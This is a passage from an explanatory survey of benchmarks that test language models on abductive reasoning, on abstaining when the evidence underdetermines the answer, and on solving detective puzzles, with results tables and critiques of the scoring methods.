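Each set of evidence in the test comes with two questions, only one of which it settles. Both prompts contain the same list of languages and the same dictionary entries. The test has 6,144 such pairs, or 12,288 questions, built from 192 templates for the rule. There are always 16 survivors, so counting them gives no hint.

These precautions followed two failed designs. In the first, a shortcut that ignored the content of the clues chose correctly between answering and abstaining 93.05 per cent of the time. In the second, the number of survivors revealed every correct choice.

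To score these choices, Xu and Guan average two rates: how often a model answers when the evidence determines the answer, and how often it abstains when the evidence doesn't. A model that always answers scores 100 and 0 per cent, and one that always abstains scores 0 and 100. Both average 50. The *decision signal* shows the same thing more directly:

$$\text{signal} = P(\text{answers} \mid \text{determined}) - P(\text{answers} \mid \text{underdetermined})$$

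A perfect model has a signal of 1. A model that answers the same share of both kinds of question has a signal of 0, whether that share is 70 per cent or 5 per cent. For correctly formatted responses, the average score is ½ + ½ × signal.

A stricter score also requires the answer to be right. Always abstaining still scores 0.5 on this measure, but always guessing scores only 0.25, because the guess is wrong half the time. A model can therefore double its strict score by abstaining more often. The most demanding measure groups the questions into sets of eight, two for each of four sets of evidence, and counts a group only if all eight responses are right.

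### Silent answers and written reasoning

Xu and Guan first gave 1,536 of the questions to eight models with up to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described the whole procedure, including when to abstain, but told the models to reason silently and write only their decision. Four models, all from the Qwen2.5 family, followed the required format often enough for their results to be informative. The table adds a much larger model, Qwen3-235B, with and without written reasoning. Its two answering rates are approximate because they are calculated from its other scores.

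| Model | Answered when determined | Answered when underdetermined | Signal | Strict score | Groups completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.5% | 99.7% | −0.003 | 0.249 | 0 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 100% | 0.000 | 0.249 | 0 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 44.3% | 45.3% | −0.010 | 0.376 | 0 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 3.0% | 2.5% | +0.005 | 0.495 | 0 of 192 |
| Qwen3-235B, silent | about 35% | about 36% | −0.005 | 0.408 | 0 of 192 |
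| Qwen3-235B, written reasoning | about 73% | about 30% | +0.431 | 0.671 | 11 of 192 |

The four silent models answered at almost the same rate whether or not the evidence determined an answer. The 7B model answered every question and the 32B model answered almost none, so the strict score doubled without any improvement in distinguishing determined questions from undetermined ones. When the four models answered a determined question, they were right about half the time, which is what guessing would achieve.

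Written reasoning changed this for the 235B model, which wrote an average of 5,427 tokens per question, compared with 13 when it answered without written reasoning. It completed only 11 of 192 groups, but a model that got each question right independently with probability 0.671 would complete only about eight. Its more serious weakness is that it still gave definite answers to about three in ten of the open questions.

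Letting smaller models write out their reasoning was not enough. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 3,868 tokens per question and reached a signal of only 0.029. When Xu and Guan let Qwen2.5-14B and 32B reason before answering, the models answered far more often (73 and 84.5 per cent of determined questions), but the increase was about the same for both kinds of question, and the signal stayed near zero.

None of these failures came from missing information, since a conventional program solved all 12,288 questions from the prompts alone. Choosing between answering and abstaining takes at most four logical operations on the three settings that the dictionary entries reveal. But the silent models had to work without writing down any intermediate steps, so their results show little about what they could do if allowed to write them.

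The study included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its largest was a compressed version of a 2025 model, and the strongest models of 2026 may do much better. All the items use variations of one mechanism, a rule that fixes one feature and frees another. More importantly, the prompt guarantees that the list of possible languages is complete, the premise Bird found hardest to establish in medicine. Because the words are invented, nothing makes "fox" a more typical answer than "owl". Someone investigating a failed pump has to think of the possible causes without a list, and some will seem more natural than others.

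### Listing everything that fits

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *HypoSpace*, tested whether models can find, on their own, every explanation that fits the evidence. In one of their three tasks, a hidden diagram of arrows shows which components of a system act on which. The model is told what changes when an experimenter disturbs each component, and proposes diagrams that fit those results.

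For example, suppose that disturbing X changes Y and Z, disturbing Y changes Z, and disturbing Z changes nothing else. X must act on Y, and Y on Z, but the evidence fits both a diagram in which X affects Z only through Y and one in which X also acts on Z directly.

The researchers measured *validity*, the share of proposals that fit the observations, and *recovery*, the share of all fitting hypotheses that the model found. A model usually got as many attempts as there were hypotheses to find, so every repetition cost it one. With up to six components, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4 recovered more than 99 per cent of the diagrams. The researchers then tried larger sets, including a second task in which the model reconstructs stacks of blocks from a view from above:

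| Model | Validity | Recovery, 160 diagrams | Recovery, 125 block arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 71.2% | 75.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 72.4% | 64.8% |
| Grok-4 | 100% | 57.7% | 79.2% |

Every proposal fit, but many repeated earlier ones. Chen and colleagues explain this with a formula for the expected recovery when a model makes *N* independent proposals from *M* fitting hypotheses, and proposes hypothesis *h* with probability *p(h)*:

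$$\mathbb{E}[\text{recovery}] = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{h}\left(1-(1-p(h))^N\right)$$

If a few hypotheses have most of the probability, the rest may take a very long time to appear. By the same formula, a generator that was equally likely to produce any of the 160 diagrams on each attempt, regardless of its earlier attempts, would recover about 63 per cent of them in 160 attempts. GPT-5 and Gemini did only moderately better, although Chen and colleagues say the model was given its earlier proposals, which should have helped it avoid repeating them.

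The third task involves logical formulas for how two parents' traits determine those of their offspring. On its hardest version, GPT-5's validity fell to 65.1 per cent and its recovery to 48.0 per cent. Allowing three times as many proposals raised Claude Opus 4's recovery by 1.8 points and lowered Gemini's by 9.9. The models' tendency to propose simple hypotheses is part of the problem. But on real data about six yeast genes, GPT-5 and Grok-4 found every hypothesis that fit, while Claude Opus 4, GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B proposed none that fit.

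An incomplete list of the surviving explanations matters more when few of them disagree with the rest. If 160 survive and they split evenly, a model that finds 71 per cent of them will almost certainly notice the disagreement. If only one disagrees, and the model is as likely to miss it as any other, the model will treat an open question as settled about three times in ten. SILICA's surviving languages split evenly, which makes their disagreement easy to notice. GPT-5 also recovered 98.8 per cent of the block arrangements when there were 27 of them, so it may well be able to find 16 surviving languages.

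### Questions with missing information

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more ordinary questions from 20 datasets, which together contain over 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. One asks how much prednisone to give a dog that has been prescribed 5 mg per kilogram, but doesn't give the dog's weight. The question fits dogs of any weight, and dogs of different weights need different doses. Other questions are unanswerable because they rest on a false premise, depend on personal opinion or concern events after the model's training, and these are not underdetermined in the same sense.

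Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in reasoning abstained 24 per cent less on average than the ordinary models they were built from, even in mathematics and science. When one of them was allowed to reason for longer, it became more accurate on answerable questions, but its abstention did not improve or got worse. The written reasoning often contained doubts or made-up versions of the missing information before the model gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model as the judge, and it agreed with human labels 88 per cent of the time, so slight differences between models mean little.

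Their main measure is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. A program that always abstained would score 100 per cent, so they also checked how often abstentions were appropriate, and found that models seldom abstained without reason. Counting all correct decisions about whether to answer has a weakness too. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) used a version of the benchmark in which 44.7 per cent of questions were unanswerable, so a model that always answered would decide correctly 55.3 per cent of the time.

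Reasoning made abstention worse in AbstentionBench but better in the largest model in SILICA. This may be because SILICA's prompt specifies exactly when to abstain, whereas a question about a dog's medicine seems to call for a dose. Training that rewards correct final answers may make models more likely to answer such questions, as Kirichenko and colleagues suspect. They also found that instructions describing when not to answer increased abstention in both ordinary and reasoning models, which suggests that the models could recognise when to abstain more often than their usual answers showed.

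In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) examined models' written reasoning to see whether they noticed when information was missing. Two reasoning models did so in 45.3 and 52.9 per cent of the relevant cases, but abstained from answering in only 18.6 and 21.1 per cent. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise concludes that reasoning models have some internal grasp of whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it.

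Gu and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was an instruction to check first whether the necessary information was there. The other was training that made the model write down whether the question was answerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it wasn't. Their figures also allow a calculation of the decision signal:

| Model | Abstained when information was missing | Answered when it was complete | Signal |
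|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | 18.6% | 100.0% | 0.19 |
| with instruction | 52.7% | 99.6% | 0.52 |
| with training | 88.5% | 92.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 21.1% | 100.0% | 0.21 |
| with instruction | 65.8% | 98.8% | 0.65 |
| with training | 72.4% | 94.7% | 0.67 |

Both remedies improved the models' ability to tell the two kinds of question apart. Training helped the DeepSeek model much more than the instruction did. For Qwen, training added 6.6 points of correct abstentions compared with the instruction, but the model also stopped answering another 4.1 per cent of the complete questions, so its ability to tell the two kinds apart barely improved further. Gu and colleagues consider this trade-off acceptable in medicine, where an unsupported answer can do more harm than an unnecessary refusal. That may be right, but it is a judgment about consequences, and a model that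 refuses to answer a complete question has still misread the evidence.

### Ambiguous behaviour

Most social behaviour fits several explanations. In one episode from Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, the narrator shares some news with friends. Sarah says in a flat voice that it is an achievement to be proud of, and turns back to her drink. She may be envious, or tired, or quite sincere. The researchers gave 604 such episodes to eight openly available models and asked about each one four times without adding any evidence. A model judge then labelled how firmly each explanation was put forward:

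| Request | Possible | Likely | Highly certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List as many explanations as you can | 93.6% | 1.6% | 4.8% |
| 2. What do you think explains it? | 53.6% | 44.6% | 1.9% |
| 3. The same, from a user who still feels unsettled | 73.6% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
| 4. The same, from a user who needs a clear answer | 60.7% | 34.2% | 4.9% |

Fong and colleagues conclude that models can become more committed to an explanation during a conversation even though the evidence stays the same. However, the largest change came when the request changed from a list to a single explanation, and the share of "likely" explanations fell between the second and fourth requests. Better support comes from a comparison in which the models received the fourth request either on its own or after the earlier exchanges, and expressed more certainty after the exchanges. The average also obscures large differences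 between models. Between the first and last requests, the share of highly certain explanations rose from 2.5 to 18.3 per cent in DeepSeek-V3.1 and fell from 3.9 to 2.2 per cent in Mistral Small.

Calling an explanation likely is not necessarily overcommitment. An investigator can say that B probably took the document while admitting that the log leaves the question open. Only the "highly certain" label clearly conflicts with the evidence, and it applied to about one explanation in twenty. In *What Did They Mean?*, Yuan, Han and Ling (2026) found less favourable results for commercial models. They collected 72 responses from GPT, Claude and Gemini to situations such as a late reply to a text message or an unusually cold supervisor, and judged that only nine genuinely preserved the uncertainty. Their sample is small, and they assessed whole responses, whereas Fong and colleagues labelled individual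 explanations. The difference matters because a response can call every explanation possible and still advise the user as if one of them were true.

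## Generating, choosing and revising explanations

Finding an explanation involves thinking of possible causes, choosing between them, and revising that choice when new evidence calls for it. Someone can be good at one of these and bad at another. In the office case, an investigator who never thinks of the cleaner may still rank A, B and C correctly. Another may rightly name B after reading the door log, but stick with B after a camera shows A at the door with B's card. Salimi and colleagues point out in their survey *Wiring the 'Why'* that research on language models has kept both uses of the word "abduction", for coming up with explanations and for judging them. A model described as "good at abduction" may therefore only be good at picking from a short list.

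Tests of abduction also differ in what they count as the right answer. It may be the true cause (which the experimenter knows but the model doesn't), the cause people find most likely, or the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If A did borrow B's card, "B" is wrong when the right answer is the true cause, but right when it is the cause people find most likely.

### Choosing from a list or starting from nothing

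*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) put 27 existing datasets into a common format and tested eight language models on 50 problems from each dataset. Four were larger models, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, and four were small enough to run locally. In 21 datasets the models got all the evidence at once, in five they had to ask for it, and in one it arrived in instalments.

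Two of the datasets, ART and e-CARE, each have a version for choosing answers and one for generating them. In ART, the model sees two observations and has to say what happened in between. In one item, the narrator's wife had Martin Luther King Day off, and later the couple spent a relaxing evening on the couch. The options are that they went cycling at the lake or had no time to do anything. Cycling is more plausible, but the observations don't force it. Models get credit on ART for the most likely explanation, and e-CARE's scoring is much the same for everyday causes and effects.

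Averaged over models and prompts, accuracy was far higher when the options were supplied. Guessing between two options is right half the time, so the middle column estimates how often the models knew the answer, assuming that they guessed whenever they didn't:

| Dataset | Choosing | Choosing, corrected for guessing | Generating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART | 84.5% | 69.0% | 38.2% |
| e-CARE | 82.8% | 65.6% | 47.5% |

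The correction removes a third of the drop on ART and about half of it on e-CARE. ART is the cleaner comparison because e-CARE's original generation task supplies both the cause and the effect and requires only the link between them.

Part of the remaining drop comes from the scoring. A model judge compared each generated explanation with one reference explanation, and its standard instructions were to give zero to any answer that named a different cause. If the reference is the cycling trip, a model that suggests a day of gardening scores zero, although gardening explains the evening on the couch just as well. The score therefore depends partly on how well a model explains the evidence and partly on whether its story matches the item writer's. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem in HypoSpace by accepting every hypothesis that fit the evidence.

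Choosing between two short explanations may not take much reasoning. Salimi and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial system that returns a choice with probabilities and writes no text. It was right on 86.7 per cent of the ART items and 88.0 per cent of the e-CARE items, slightly better than the average language model. It did much worse when the evidence was long. It scored 50.7 per cent on medical cases from DiagnosisArena, against 74.7 per cent for the best language model, and fell further behind on detective stories.

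### The causes of events in the news

ART's stories are only two sentences long, but the competition described in *SemEval-2026 Task 12* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) required systems to find the causes of real events in about 20 news reports per topic, some deliberately irrelevant. Each question had four options, and more than one could be right. One question was why videos of an assassination circulated on social media. The only option counted as correct was that a man fired twice at Shinzo Abe. The other three were that the shooter used a handmade gun, that security staff arrested the suspect, and that Abe became deputy chief cabinet secretary in the early 2000s.

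The task was to find the most plausible *direct* cause of an event, so systems had to separate it from background conditions. For a flood, the right answer would be "heavy rain" and not "climate warming", even if the warming contributed. To build the answer key, the organisers had three language models score each earlier event as a possible cause. Three people then labelled the pairs of events as having no causal relation, a moderate one or a strong one. Their agreement was only 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the organisers discarded the pairs on which all three disagreed.

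The winning system still scored 0.95, under scoring that gives half a point for an incomplete answer and nothing for an answer that includes any wrong cause. GPT-4 had scored about 0.69 in a trial on 200 questions. One team reached 0.88 just by training GPT-4.1 mini on the competition's practice questions. The trained systems may have learned where these labellers draw the line between a direct cause and background. That skill is useful, but it depends on the labellers' convention as well as on what the reports establish.

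### The simplest explanation

Sun and Saparov (2025), in *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, gave credit for simplicity instead. In their test, InAbHyD, a program builds a tree of invented categories, hides some of the facts about them, and lists observations that the hidden facts would explain. The model has to propose hypotheses that explain the observations. Here is one of the smaller examples, slightly condensed:

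- *Known:* Rompuses, sarpers and gergits are dalpists. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist.
- *Observed:* Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rainy.
- *Hidden:* Dalpists are rainy.

"Dalpists are rainy" explains all three observations. So do three separate hypotheses, that rompuses are rainy, that sarpers are rainy and that Jerry is rainy. Sun and Saparov call both answers weakly correct, because both explain everything, but only the first is strongly correct, because it matches the hidden fact. They also grade how economical an answer is. Write *n(h)* for the number of times hypothesis *h* appears in the proofs of the observations. If the proposed set *H* explains everything, its quality compared with the hidden set *H\** is

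$$q(H) = \frac{\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} n(h)}{\frac{1}{|H^*|}\sum_{h \in H^*} n(h)}$$

and otherwise it is 0. The hidden fact about dalpists appears in three proofs, so the denominator is 3. Each of the separate hypotheses appears in one, so the numerator is 1 and the quality is one third.

With one hidden fact and a single category, every model scored above 80 per cent. Problems with several hidden facts were much harder. Most models fell from above 80 per cent to below 50 when the tree grew from one level to two, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. GPT-5.4 and o3 did better than the older Llama3-70B and explained the observations almost every time on the smaller trees, but their hypotheses matched the hidden facts less often. Some errors were logical, such as writing "rompuses are dalpists" when the answer was "dalpists are rompuses". Other answers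 were only redundant, because the model added a hypothesis that another one already covered or repeated an observation as its own explanation.

The wasteful answers may not be worse. Nobody in the example has observed a gergit, and gergits may be dry, so the evidence doesn't force the conclusion that all dalpists are rainy. That conclusion also claims more than the three separate hypotheses do together, so it can't be more probable. Sun and Saparov defend their measure by assuming that theories with fewer axioms are more probable from the start. This is reasonable for guessing which fact the program hid, since the program hides facts about whole categories, but it can't be right about how probable it is that dalpists are rainy. A model that gives the three narrow hypotheses fails to guess the hidden fact, but it goes less far beyond the evidence.

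### Explanations that a program can check

In *ABD* (Batzoglou, 2026), each problem contains a general rule that normally holds and several small worlds of 9 to 12 objects in which some objects break it. The model has to write one rule that picks out the exceptions in every world. A program checks whether the result is consistent, rather than comparing it with a single correct answer.

Suppose the general rule is that anyone who reports to a manager has a badge. Ann at one firm and Carl at another both report to a manager but have no badge. Each also shares an office with someone. The rule "people who share an office are exceptions" removes the conflict in both firms, but it also makes unnecessary exceptions of people who share an office and do have badges. A model could always remove the conflict by calling everybody an exception, so Batzoglou counts how many exceptions a rule makes beyond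 the minimum needed.

Eleven models attempted 600 problems. These are the results for six of them, with the length of a rule measured in symbols:

| Model | Rule works in the worlds shown | Extra exceptions per world | Average length | Rule works in fresh worlds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 98.8% | 1.05 | 14.7 | 62.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 98.0% | 1.30 | 12.3 | 69.7% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 95.9% | 1.55 | 10.8 | 80.6% |
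| Grok 4.1 Fast | 95.2% | 1.51 | 11.0 | 82.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.2% | 0.42 | 65.9 | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 19.8% | 3.04 | 6.9 | 19.0% |

GPT-5.4 made the fewest unnecessary exceptions by a wide margin, but its rules were about five times as long as those of the other strong models and seldom worked in fresh worlds. Batzoglou interprets such rules as patching the worlds case by case, like an explanation of the missing badges that describes Ann and Carl so exactly that it fits nobody else. Few exceptions and short rules are both forms of simplicity, but GPT-5.4 avoided exceptions by using longer rules. The fresh worlds weren't harder, because Batzoglou had added worlds designed to defeat shortcuts only to the original sets.

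In one version of the test, some facts about each world are unknown, and the rule must work whatever they turn out to be. This is close to requiring a conclusion that the evidence forces. The strongest models nearly always met this requirement in the worlds they had seen, but their rules often failed in new ones.

### What written reasoning adds

When models had all the evidence at once, Salimi and colleagues compared direct answers with answers that followed a chain of thought. They conclude that a chain of thought helps when the explanation has to come from linking several premises or findings, and often hurts when the model has to come up with a hypothesis freely. These are the cases they cite:

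| Dataset | Model | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuLR (logic) | Qwen-3.5-4B | 13.3% | 68.0% |
| ProofWriter (missing facts in a set of rules) | Gemma-4-E2B | 15.3% | 52.7% |
| MedCaseReasoning (diagnosis) | Qwen-3.5-4B | 23.3% | 42.7% |
| UniADILR (logic) | Gemma-4-E4B | 40.0% | 2.7% |
| Matter to Mechanism (materials science) | GPT-5.6-Luna | 76.7% | 64.7% |
| UNcommonsense (unusual situations) | Qwen-3.5-2B | 34.7% | 18.7% |

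Some results don't fit that pattern. UniADILR, where chain of thought lowered scores the most, is itself a test of formal logic, yet Gemini's score on it rose from 72.0 to 76.0 per cent with chain of thought. On NeuLR, the gains were mostly among the smaller models, and Gemini lost 2.7 points. The Qwen models also left many of their chains of thought unfinished, and the scores include only the completed ones.

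A model judge then split the chains into steps and looked for differences between chains that ended in right answers and chains that ended in wrong ones. The earliest difference was in *unresolved contradiction*, where a later step contradicts an earlier one and the model never acknowledges it. Steps involved in such contradictions were more common in the failed chains from the beginning, before the model had settled on a hypothesis. However, this can't be used as an early warning while a model is still reasoning, because the judge saw the whole chain, and a first step counts as contradicted only because of what the model wrote later.

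The judge also rated whether each step reasoned from the evidence towards an explanation or assumed an explanation and then defended it. On a scale where 1 means working from the evidence, the three models examined most closely averaged 0.70 for correct answers and 0.69 for incorrect ones. Reasoning that led to correct answers used more of the supplied observations (72 against 61 per cent) and compared the candidate explanations more thoroughly. Starting with a hunch therefore seems to matter less than checking it against the evidence and rival explanations, although written reasoning may not fully show how a model reached its answer.

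### Asking for evidence

In AbductionBench's five interactive datasets, the model has to decide what to ask, as a doctor does with a patient. Four of the datasets are medical, and another program gives the patient's or examiner's answers. The fifth is about faults in cloud computing systems. The results were poor. The best model reached 58 per cent on VivaBench, one of the medical sets, and 10 per cent on the cloud faults, where four of the eight models solved none.

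The judge decided whether each question or test was relevant to the correct answer. The relevant share fell as the episodes went on, from 52 to 25 per cent for Gemini and from 37 to 18 per cent for GPT-5.6-Luna. Some of this decline occurs because easy cases end sooner, so the later turns come mostly from hard ones. Only 35 per cent of episodes began with a relevant question, but 39.7 per cent of those ended in a correct diagnosis, compared with 16.6 per cent of the rest. A relevant first question may help the diagnosis, or models may be more likely to ask one when the right disease is already among their hypotheses.

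The standard of relevance also has a drawback. A judge who knows the answer could easily call a question irrelevant when it is useful for ruling out other explanations. When Semmelweis had the priest take another route, the result did not point directly to the students' hands, but it ruled out a rival explanation.

*LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026) tested a similar skill in formal systems such as the lambda calculus, a minimal language for computing with functions. Its framework, Elenchos, pairs a reference system with a copy in which one or more rules may have changed. The model has to determine whether any rules changed and, if so, which ones. The models often recognised that a system was different but struggled to identify the change. When several changes interacted, they frequently found only some of them. More reasoning helped modestly,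 though the researchers describe that result as preliminary.

Some of this gap is expected, since a single unexpected output proves that something has changed, while identifying the changed rule requires ruling out the other changes that would have produced the same output. But a model that correctly reports a fault may sound just as sure when it names the cause, and its success in detecting the fault is a poor reason to trust that explanation.

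### Changing the answer

Salimi and colleagues also tested whether models change their explanations as evidence accumulates. They took 57 cases from AthenaBench, a cybersecurity dataset in which the task is to name the hacking group behind an attack. The cases involve 39 groups, and each case has 15 to 25 pieces of evidence about the group's profile and motives, its techniques and its documented earlier incidents. The models received these over four to six turns, usually four pieces at a time. After every turn they had to name one group, with all earlier evidence and their own earlier answers still in view. They couldn't ask for anything or decline to answer. A model judge checked the answers because many groups have several names.

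Eight models each worked through 50 of the cases once, for a total of 400 episodes. The model named the same group at every turn in 314 episodes (78.5 per cent). It changed its answer at least once in the other 86, but only 7 episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and 2 went from right to wrong. Gemini's accuracy rose from 40 to 44 per cent and GPT-5.6-Luna's from 24 to 30, while the other six models finished with the accuracy they started with. Qwen-3.5-2B changed its answer in 48 per cent of its episodes, and its final answer was never right.

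By these figures, the first answer was right in 74 episodes and the last in 79. At most 72 of the 314 unchanging answers can have been correct, so the models repeated the same wrong name throughout at least 242 episodes, about three fifths of the total.

Salimi and colleagues conclude that models anchor on the explanation they form from the first evidence, but the experiment can't separate this plausible reading from two others. A model may know too little about a group to name it, however much evidence it gets. Giving the models all the evidence at once would test this. If they still scored about 20 per cent, the order of the evidence would hardly matter. Alternatively, the later evidence may have changed a model's confidence without changing its first choice. In the office case, a log that lowered the probability of A's guilt from 0.7 to 0.5 would leave A as the chief suspect, so someone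 who had to name one person would still name A.

The conditions were also unfavourable to revision, because the researchers switched off the models' built-in reasoning in all the tasks with several turns, or set it to the minimum for Gemini, where it can't be switched off. They tested no top-tier model and none from Anthropic. With 50 problems, the margin of error on a single score can reach 14 points either way, and Gemini's improvement amounts to two cases. An open model, gpt-oss-120b, graded both the free-form answers and the reasoning. The researchers looked over samples of its decisions but didn't measure its accuracy systematically. The revision rate is too low to be explained by sampling error, but the same models may revise more often with their reasoning switched on.

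The board game Concept provides a simpler test of the same ability. One player chooses a word or phrase and hints at it by marking symbols on a board, and the others guess. For example, "building", "metal" and a blue, white and red flag should lead to the Eiffel Tower. The right answer is whatever the first player had in mind, even if another phrase fits the clues equally well. In *Do You Get the Hint?*, Gevers and Daelemans (2025) collected about 1,100 English rounds from an online gaming site and gave the clues to seven models. People found the answer in 92 per cent of the rounds. The best model, Llama 3.3 70B, found it in 35 per cent, or 39 per cent excluding rounds with incomplete clues.

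The gap between people and the models is smaller than it appears from these numbers. The models had ten guesses, whereas people could keep guessing, and people solved only 63 per cent of the rounds within ten guesses. Several people could also guess in the same round. Six of the seven models had only ten tokens for each reply. The seventh, a reasoning model, had 1,000 and sometimes ran out before it reached an answer. All the models date from 2024 or 2025.

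The models often repeated a wrong guess, even though the prompt listed every guess that had already failed. This is harder to excuse, because the list had ruled those answers out, whereas a model that kept its answer in the hacking cases might have had some reason to. In a second version, the models received the clues step by step, as the human players had, along with those players' wrong guesses. Every model did worse, and the best score fell to 31 per cent. The models had fewer attempts in most rounds, which may explain some of the fall. When a model and the human players both solved a round, the model usually needed fewer guesses.

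## Detective stories as tests of inference

In Concept, another phrase may fit the symbols as well as the one the first player had in mind. In a *fair-play* mystery, by contrast, the writer promises that the story contains every clue the reader needs and that the clues leave only one solution. The reader's challenge is to find it before the detective explains it. If the writer keeps the promise, the evidence forces the answer.

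The writer also tries to make a different answer attractive. Someone who turned the office case into a mystery would put A's record and A's grudge on the first page and mention the fingerprint reader in passing. *How good a detective is an AI?* describes friends playing Sherlock Holmes Consulting Detective, a board game in which players choose which leads to follow and read a passage for each. The central trap in their case is that every detail seems to mark one man as the intended victim, and the friends wrongly concluded that he was.

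Detective fiction has its own typical culprits. Regular readers know that a suspect introduced on page one with a grudge and a criminal record is rarely guilty. A model trained on thousands of mysteries could therefore pick a less obvious suspect, such as a quiet nephew, without using the clues. This makes a correct name weak evidence that the model solved the case. A test provides stronger evidence if its clues allow only one solution and its score reflects the argument as well as the name.

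### Five-minute mysteries

The website 5 Minute Mystery publishes short puzzles by professional and aspiring writers, which typically end just as a character announces who did it. *True Detective* (Del and Fishel, 2022) uses 191 of them as a test. The stories average about 1,200 words, and most offer four possible answers. The site records how often readers succeed at their first attempt, with nearly 2,000 attempts per puzzle on average, which provides an unusually large human sample for comparison.

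When Del and Fishel tested GPT-4 in 2023, it did little better than chance if it had to answer at once, and worse than the average reader even with a chain of thought. In November 2026, Salimi and colleagues reported a score of 73.3 per cent for Gemini-3.8-Flash on a sample of 50 of the puzzles, as part of AbductionBench:

| Solver | Right answers | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 24% | 0% |
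| GPT-4, direct answer | 27% | 4% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 38% | 18% |
| Average reader | 47% | 30% |
| Gemini-3.8-Flash (50 puzzles) | 73% | 65% |
| Ten best readers | 80–90% | 74–87% |
| GPT-4, given the writer's solution | 83% | 78% |

The last column corrects for guessing in the same way as for ART and e-CARE. Its values may be too low, because a reader misled by the story does worse than chance.

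With 50 puzzles, the margin of error on Gemini's score is about 12 points either way, so Gemini was clearly ahead of the average reader and possibly level with the best ones. Most of the other systems in AbductionBench were not clearly ahead of the average reader. The average score across all of them was about 41 per cent, and Jev, which picks an option without writing anything, scored 36.

Some of the rise since 2023 may come from memorisation. The puzzles have been online for years, and Leelawat and Griffin (2026) warn in *Watson & Holmes* that the models' training data may have included them. They give the same warning about WHODUNIT, a test based on published fiction by writers such as Agatha Christie and Arthur Conan Doyle. GPT-4o named the culprit in 84 per cent of those stories, and changing the characters' names lowered its accuracy by only 1 to 3 per cent. The model may have worked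 out the solutions, or it may equally have recognised the plots despite the new names.

### The department store murder

Some of these puzzles may have more than one solution. Del and Fishel acknowledge that some may be ill-defined, since even the best readers miss 10 to 20 per cent and GPT-4 missed 17 per cent when given the writer's own explanation.

One of the puzzles, the "Department Store Murder", shows how a solution can fall slightly short of being forced. A salesman called Leon finds a customer, Louis, stabbed to death in a fitting room at 11:10. Leon last saw Louis alive at 10:36. There are four suspects:

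- Ed had already left the fitting room by 10:25 and gone to look at shoes.
- Gene browsed for a while and left without trying anything on.
- George was at the till with Leon from 10:50 until after 11:00, then paid and left.
- Justin took a green sweater into the fitting room at 10:45 and left the department at 11:04 without buying it.

The answer is Justin, the only suspect Leon saw enter the fitting room after Louis was last known to be alive. This proves Justin's guilt only if Leon saw everyone who went in. The story says Leon always knew where the customers were, but also that so many were hard to keep track of, and Leon spent at least ten minutes on George's order. Ed could have walked back from the shoes during that time. The store's security officer names the murderer only after watching tapes that the reader never sees.

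GPT-5.6-Luna got this case wrong. Its chain of thought worked through the times, called Justin a likely suspect, considered whether he was a red herring, and concluded that the security footage needed checking. The model then answered "Ed". Salimi and colleagues criticise it for requesting evidence it could not get. The request seems fair, since the detective in the story needed the tapes too. Naming Ed is much harder to defend, because nothing in the reasoning had made him the best candidate.

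Scoring by the chosen letter gives this attempt a zero, the same as an attempt that never followed the timeline. The prompt had also warned the model that the obvious reading of such puzzles is usually wrong. A model could use this advice about the genre to score better without reasoning any better about fitting rooms. In their earlier survey, Salimi and colleagues likewise had models answer True Detective puzzles with only an option number.

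### Answering as the clues come in

Leelawat and Griffin wanted a test with free-form answers, cases not published online, and human players under controlled conditions. They adapted Watson & Holmes, a tabletop game in which players visit places in Victorian London and read a card at each one. The publisher sells the cases only in print, so they are unlikely to be in any model's training text.

The researchers removed the bidding and racing between players and kept eleven cases with 37 questions. Each case has an introduction and about 15 locations, and averages 2,900 words. The player reads the introduction and answers all the questions, then repeatedly chooses a location, reads its card, and answers all the questions again until no locations are left. At each step, a model sees all the text it has uncovered so far but not its own earlier answers, so those answers can't influence its new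 ones.

The questions go beyond the culprit's name. In the game's tutorial case, one question is exactly how John Bont died. There is foam around his mouth and a puncture wound on his chest, under a small red stain on his shirt. Someone has recently bought strychnine and a medical kit. Strychnine is so bitter that Bont would have noticed it in food or tea, so it must have been injected. A player who wrote only "poison" would have only part of the answer.

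Each answer gets 0 to 3 points, where 1 means that some elements are right, 2 that most are, and 3 that all are. If *s*ₜ is the score after *t* of the *n* locations, the overall score is

$$\text{overall} = \frac{1}{2}\left(s_n + \frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{t=0}^{n} s_t\right)$$

so half of it depends on the final answers and half on the average over all stages. GPT-4.1 did the grading with a detailed marking guide for each question. On a set of sample answers it gave the same mark as a human marker 87.4 per cent of the time, and two human markers agreed with each other 88.6 per cent of the time. That is good support for the grading, although the sample answers were written by the experimenters and may have been easier to mark than real ones.

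Five computer science students at University College London played the same cases. These are some of the results:

| Solver | Average over all stages | Final answers | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.87 | 1.32 | 1.10 |
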